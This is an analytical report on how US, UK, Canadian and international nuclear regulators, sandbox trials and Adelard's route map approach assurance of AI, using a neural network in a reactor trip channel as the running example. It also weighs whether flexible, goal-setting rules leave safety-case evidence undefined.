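The regulations also mostly do not specify how to perform a calculation, except that they call for physics-based models of the emergency core cooling system and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking). A network could estimate the boiling margin without breaking a rule about methods, but it could not simply replace the physics-based model of emergency cooling. The guides are weaker because they give reviewers too little help in judging the network's answer. The usual check is to set some data aside and see whether the network's error on them is similar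 to its error in training. The institute had good reason to want specialists to recommend further checks, because if one simulator produced all the data, the set-aside part contains the same simplifications as the rest.

Periodic testing is the largest category among the 71 guides. The gap in these guides concerns who does the testing, but for a protection network it matters more that periodic tests cannot reveal an error present since training. The institute expects more of the tests done before a plant starts up, when AI in a safety system would need full testing, including tests of software malfunction and of the fail-safe design.

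The institute's most surprising finding was that the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety software are adequate for AI, apart from possible additions. Adelard, by contrast, argues that much of the normal evidence is missing because nobody can trace a requirement into the weights. The two views are compatible if the institute was mainly judging whether the guides can accommodate AI. Developers can follow a guide on version control as easily for a network as for any other program, but not a guide that relies on reviewers reading the code.

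The institute also advised that a fail-safe design should actively identify inputs very different from those used in development, identify anomalous outputs, and include ways to correct errors or stop them spreading. This amounts to a runtime monitor with a fallback channel. But the advice, as reported, sets no limit on how many errors the monitor may miss or how long it may take, which determine whether the control rods drop in time.

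### What the NRC has done since

Four of the institute's six recommendations were for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and computations and predictions. The other two were to examine the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the agencies that regulate medicines and aviation as possible examples to follow.

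An NRC working group took up the recommendations. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that it discussed nine options and preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. It was less in favor of the other four: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards, changing nothing, and writing new regulations. Each technical area would use the form that suited it, starting with topics such as online monitoring and cybersecurity. Starting there is sensible because industry is already considering uses in those areas, but guidance on protection systems will probably come later.

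The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence*, last reviewed in late October 2026, lists a steering committee, a September 2025 strategic plan and a September 2026 public workshop among the agency's accomplishments, but no guide for evaluating AI. The NRC is also developing a method with French and German partners for using language-processing software in regulatory work. The American part of the work applies the method to reports of plant events and leaves the judgement to experts. Such software might help analysts find digital failures in old records, but it is not directly relevant to a trip channel.

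After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its web pages, so readers may find this work under either term. The agency says both terms refer to the same technologies. The new one therefore does not indicate how capable a system is, and it includes networks as simple as one that calculates a boiling ratio from four measurements.

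### Four regions of risk

The 2024 paper by the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sorts uses of AI by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious the consequences of its failure would be.

| | People use or check the output | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region one | Region two |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region three | Region four |

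Region three includes tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems. People can verify the output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could still do serious harm and could affect several plants that use the same tool. The regulators place control and protection algorithms in region four, where people may not be able to verify the output in a reasonable time. Either the AI must then work properly, or more robust equipment must compensate for its failure.

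The boiling-margin network belongs in region four because it acts within seconds, even though it has very little autonomy. The regulators distinguish automation, which follows rules fixed in advance, from autonomy, which can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. They give the reactor protection system as an example of automation. A fixed network in a trip channel fits neither description well. It can only supply a number to a comparator, but no engineer wrote the rule that produces that number.

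The network's region also depends on the systems around it. If conventional trips protect the fuel by themselves, a missed trip by the network has little effect on safety, and the network arguably moves down to region two. It would still need some scrutiny there, because its spurious trips would put demands on other safety equipment.

For uses that no standard covers, the regulators suggest that the owner start with the closest existing standards, identify where they cannot be applied, and add protection against the remaining risk. They also accept that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

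The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance in any of the three countries, and approval by one regulator would not bind the others. A developer can expect close scrutiny in region four, but the paper does not specify what evidence would be enough there or in any other region.

### The 2023 trial: a glovebox and ageing structures

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste disposal in England, ran what they describe as the nuclear industry's first sandbox. They reported on it in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*.

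A panel from industry and universities scored possible applications and chose two. In one, AI would use plant data to support claims about structural integrity. It is hard to predict where defects will appear and how they will grow. In the other, AI would control a robot inside a glovebox in real time. Contributors included EDF Energy, Sellafield, Rolls-Royce and several universities.

Adelard drafted a mock case, built on three claims about the system:

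- its requirements are sufficiently defined
- it meets them at the start
- it will go on meeting them

Participants challenged these claims in a first workshop and picked four topics for each application to examine in depth. For each topic, they asked whether enough evidence was likely to exist or whether the problem would stop the project. The organisers had planned to build the case in sequence, but changed the plan when the panel pointed out that serious problems might then emerge only near the end.

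In the notes on the glovebox, participants asked whether there was a safe state and how to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis on machine learning, questions that a protection engineer would recognise. They also proposed comparing the greatest force the robot's arms could exert with the force the glovebox could withstand. If the arms are too weak to break the box, no command can make them breach it by force, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. A mechanical stop on the spray valve works on the same principle. The notes also outline a gradual introduction, in which the AI learns from the operator, then works under supervision, and finally acts alone.

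ONR and the Environment Agency found it hard to substantiate the reliability of an AI system and suggested other grounds for accepting its performance, such as showing that it meets its functional requirements. They wanted a hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system and a clear comparison with conventional technology. When an AI system moves to a new operation, its owner should assume the existing training data are no longer adequate. Their report also warns that a change in the noise in the data can degrade the output, as it did in the experiments with the recurrent network for the sodium-cooled reactor.

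### The 2025–26 trial: welds and waste

The second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with £261,028 of government money, according to ONR (2025). ONR (2026) reports that more than 20 people from ten organisations took part. The industrial partners were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point C. The project grouped their four applications into two, one that interprets X-ray images of welds and one that separates intermediate-level from low-level radioactive waste.

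Both uses involve a model that is trained on labelled examples to do one task and does not learn in service. The boiling-margin network is the same general kind of model, but its input is four numbers instead of an image.

The partners began with two-hour online meetings, then held half-day workshops, and finally met in person for full days on the hardest topics. They kept the three claims from 2023 and compared each proposal with a conventional alternative. They also studied a University of York framework for assuring machine learning, to learn from work on cars.

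ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether a real system would be acceptable depends on its detailed design and how its owner uses it. ONR does not treat the findings as a formal position, and an independent team would assess any actual application. ONR plans to review progress with the partners after about a year.

The workshop found no obstacle, but this shows only that a safety case may be possible, not that an inspector would accept one. The participants discussed mock cases based on limited information, and the short timetable kept them from covering more topics or involving more suppliers.

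### Applying the trial cases to a reactor trip

Neither sandbox examined a reactor protection function. An inspector can look at a doubtful weld image again, and workers can set aside a doubtful piece of waste and measure it by another method. A trip channel has no time for a second look. The three claims can still be applied to it, as in this illustration:

| Claim | Reading weld images | Estimating the boiling margin |
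|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | Experts agree which marks count as defects | The ratio may exceed the subchannel code's by no more than 0.02 |
| The system meets them at the start | Tests on images that experts have labelled | Proof over the input region and simulated demands |
| The system goes on meeting them | Experts recheck a sample of welds | Checks for drift in the inputs, with few real demands to learn from |

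The first claim is easier to make for the boiling-margin network than for the weld reader, because the code gives a definite number, while experts may disagree about a faint mark on an image. The third claim is much harder to make for the boiling-margin network, because its trip function may face only 50 demands in the life of the plant. That is too few to reveal a decline from one missed trip in 1,000 demands to one in 100. If inspectors recheck 1,000 welds a year, they can estimate how often the weld reader is wrong and notice if it gets worse.

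For the same reason, phased deployment would help less with the boiling-margin network than with the robot. A year of supervised work shows how a robot handles the ordinary tasks it will later do alone. A year of running alongside the conventional trips would reveal the network's false alarms but probably not its missed trips, so the owner would have little new evidence for giving it safety credit.

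The warning about training data does apply here. If a plant changes to a new fuel design, the pattern of boiling may change. The owner should then assume that the network needs new data and a new justification, even if the instruments and the ordinary code stay the same.

### Adelard's conclusions and ONR's response

Adelard completed two reports for ONR in March 2026. The first covers the characteristics and assurance of AI. Although AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, Adelard does not think this rules them out of operations involving nuclear material. An owner may still be able to make an adequate case by relying on the system around the AI or on a net reduction in risk.

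Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to the order in which the industry should introduce AI.

| Stage | Kind of use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal risk to safety | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| 2 | Safety-related, with failures bounded by the rest of the system | A trip function backed up by a conventional system or an operator |
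| 3 | Safety-related and hard to bound, but with tolerable consequences | A deep network whose decisions a simpler model can veto |
| 4 | Safety-critical, with tight restrictions on the AI | None given |

A trip function appears as early as the second stage. The example depends on the backup, which for the boiling margin would have to be conventional because an operator could not act in time. Adelard adds that the AI would still need some assurance, because false trips shut the plant down. For the fourth stage, Adelard considers current assurance methods immature and warns that restrictions strict enough to make the AI safe might remove its advantage over conventional equipment.

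The route map also grades risk by the effect of a failure and by whether monitors or people can detect it. A failure with a significant effect on safety functions is medium-risk if it is detectable and high-risk if it is not. For a minor effect, the corresponding grades are low and medium. A false ratio of 1.6 is plausible and therefore hard to detect, so the network is high-risk if it is the only protection against a low margin. If conventional trips can protect the fuel without the network, its failures have at most a minor effect, so the risk is medium. Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of the grading because it may be hard to determine for AI.

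The research programme has three overlapping phases. The first identifies gaps and lasts one to two years. In the second, over one to five years, regulators would update their principles and accept the first AI systems for uses that need only low integrity. Critical uses would follow in the third, over three to ten years. Adelard drew up the original route map in a study completed in 2021, and in 2026 it still placed the industry early in the first phase. The pace depends partly on how much the industry wants the technology.

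Eleven research topics accompany the programme. Several would apply to a protection network, including the limits of testing, the requirements for safety monitors, and the risks when a system or its training data change over time. Another would turn typical AI failures into a set of prompts for hazard analysis, similar to the words analysts use now, such as "more", "less" and "late". Adelard recommends developing methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy. A boiling-margin network would count as AI with limited control.

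ONR has published the reports without endorsing or rejecting their conclusions. The ONR page that introduces them, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, repeats Adelard's summaries. One of Adelard's suggestions is to consider replacing the two-part justification for computer systems with more detailed claims about a system's properties, but ONR's draft principles of July 2026 keep the two parts.

The sandbox report of April 2026 gives a better idea of ONR's own view. ONR acknowledges that AI may have different failure modes and that there may be no consensus on how to assure it. It expects owners to keep the resulting uncertainty within a tolerable level of risk, if necessary by adding protective measures during commissioning and early operation. This is similar to Adelard's approach, which relies on the surrounding system. For a protection network, however, uneventful early operation would be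 a poor reason to remove the extra measures.

### Work at the IAEA

In its April 2026 report, ONR says it is working with the IAEA on a technical document about the implications of AI for safety and security, but gives no title or publication date. Covering the two subjects together is useful because an attacker could deliberately exploit a network's rare failures. The document may eventually give national regulators a common starting point, but it would not bind them, because IAEA technical documents are not safety standards.

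The agency also runs an innovation network for operating plants and those due to start within about five years. Dennis lists working groups on AI and on instrumentation and control among its activities. A neural network used in a protection system would concern both groups.

### Whether flexible rules are enough

ONR argues that goal-setting regulation accommodates new technology better than a rules-based system, whose laws, standards and guidance take time to mature. It says the second sandbox confirmed this advantage. That claim seems too strong, because the sandbox did not test the same proposals under a rules-based system. The NRC, whose rules are more prescriptive, also considers its framework generally sufficient.

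Lamb records that at the NRC's 2024 workshop the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, also asked for a flexible framework that would encourage innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. The Oak Ridge *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* also favours guidance over new regulations, on the ground that guidance would encourage development without adding regulatory uncertainty.

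The best-developed criticism comes from Adelard, whose first 2026 report was written by Nick Chozos, Luke Emmet, Gareth Fletcher and Luke Hinde. Adelard observes that many organisations have published principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, but have said very little about how to apply them to an actual system. The principles can conflict, and a system that meets them all may still be unsafe. Adelard wants each principle broken down into claims, with the evidence that would support each claim. It proposes this as research for the regulator to build on and does not reject goal-setting itself.

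A principle of explainability does not specify what the boiling-margin network would have to provide. It might require a reason for each output, a proof about the network's behaviour over a range of inputs, or only a record of the inputs and the version used. These demand very different amounts of work, and only the proof would rule out a false output of 1.6. Adelard, a consultancy that does this kind of research, has a commercial interest in recommending more of it, but this gap in the principle is clear without relying on Adelard's word.

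In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the NRC staff, who presented the working group's findings, calls federal regulations fairly flexible but says that matters become "more nuanced" when someone has to verify explainability and similar qualities. He later acknowledged that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether a submission is complete. In his slides, he recommends meeting early and sharing draft reports, which have helped in the past. ONR offers sandboxes, and companies at the 2024 workshop asked the NRC to consider doing the same.

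Early discussion lets an applicant find out what reviewers want before spending money on the wrong tests. But what one company learns in a meeting may not reach others, and different reviewers may ask for different evidence. The sandbox findings are public, but they do not bind the team that would judge a real application.

There is also a good argument against defining the evidence too soon, and Adelard wants to discourage premature standards. A badly chosen requirement could be worse than none. If a guide required only 99 per cent accuracy on a test set, a network could pass while getting every loss-of-flow accident wrong, as long as these accidents made up less than 1 per cent of the set.

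On balance, the regulators' rules can accommodate a neural network, but the critics are right that they leave the hardest part of a safety case undefined. This gap is tolerable for a network with trip-only authority, because the decisive evidence is about the conventional trips and their isolation from the network. For a network given safety credit, the missing guidance could determine whether the safety case is accepted. Even before standards mature, a guide could fill part of the gap by requiring applicants to explain how they chose their test demands, report the largest dangerous errors as well as the average, and disclose how many trained versions failed before one passed.
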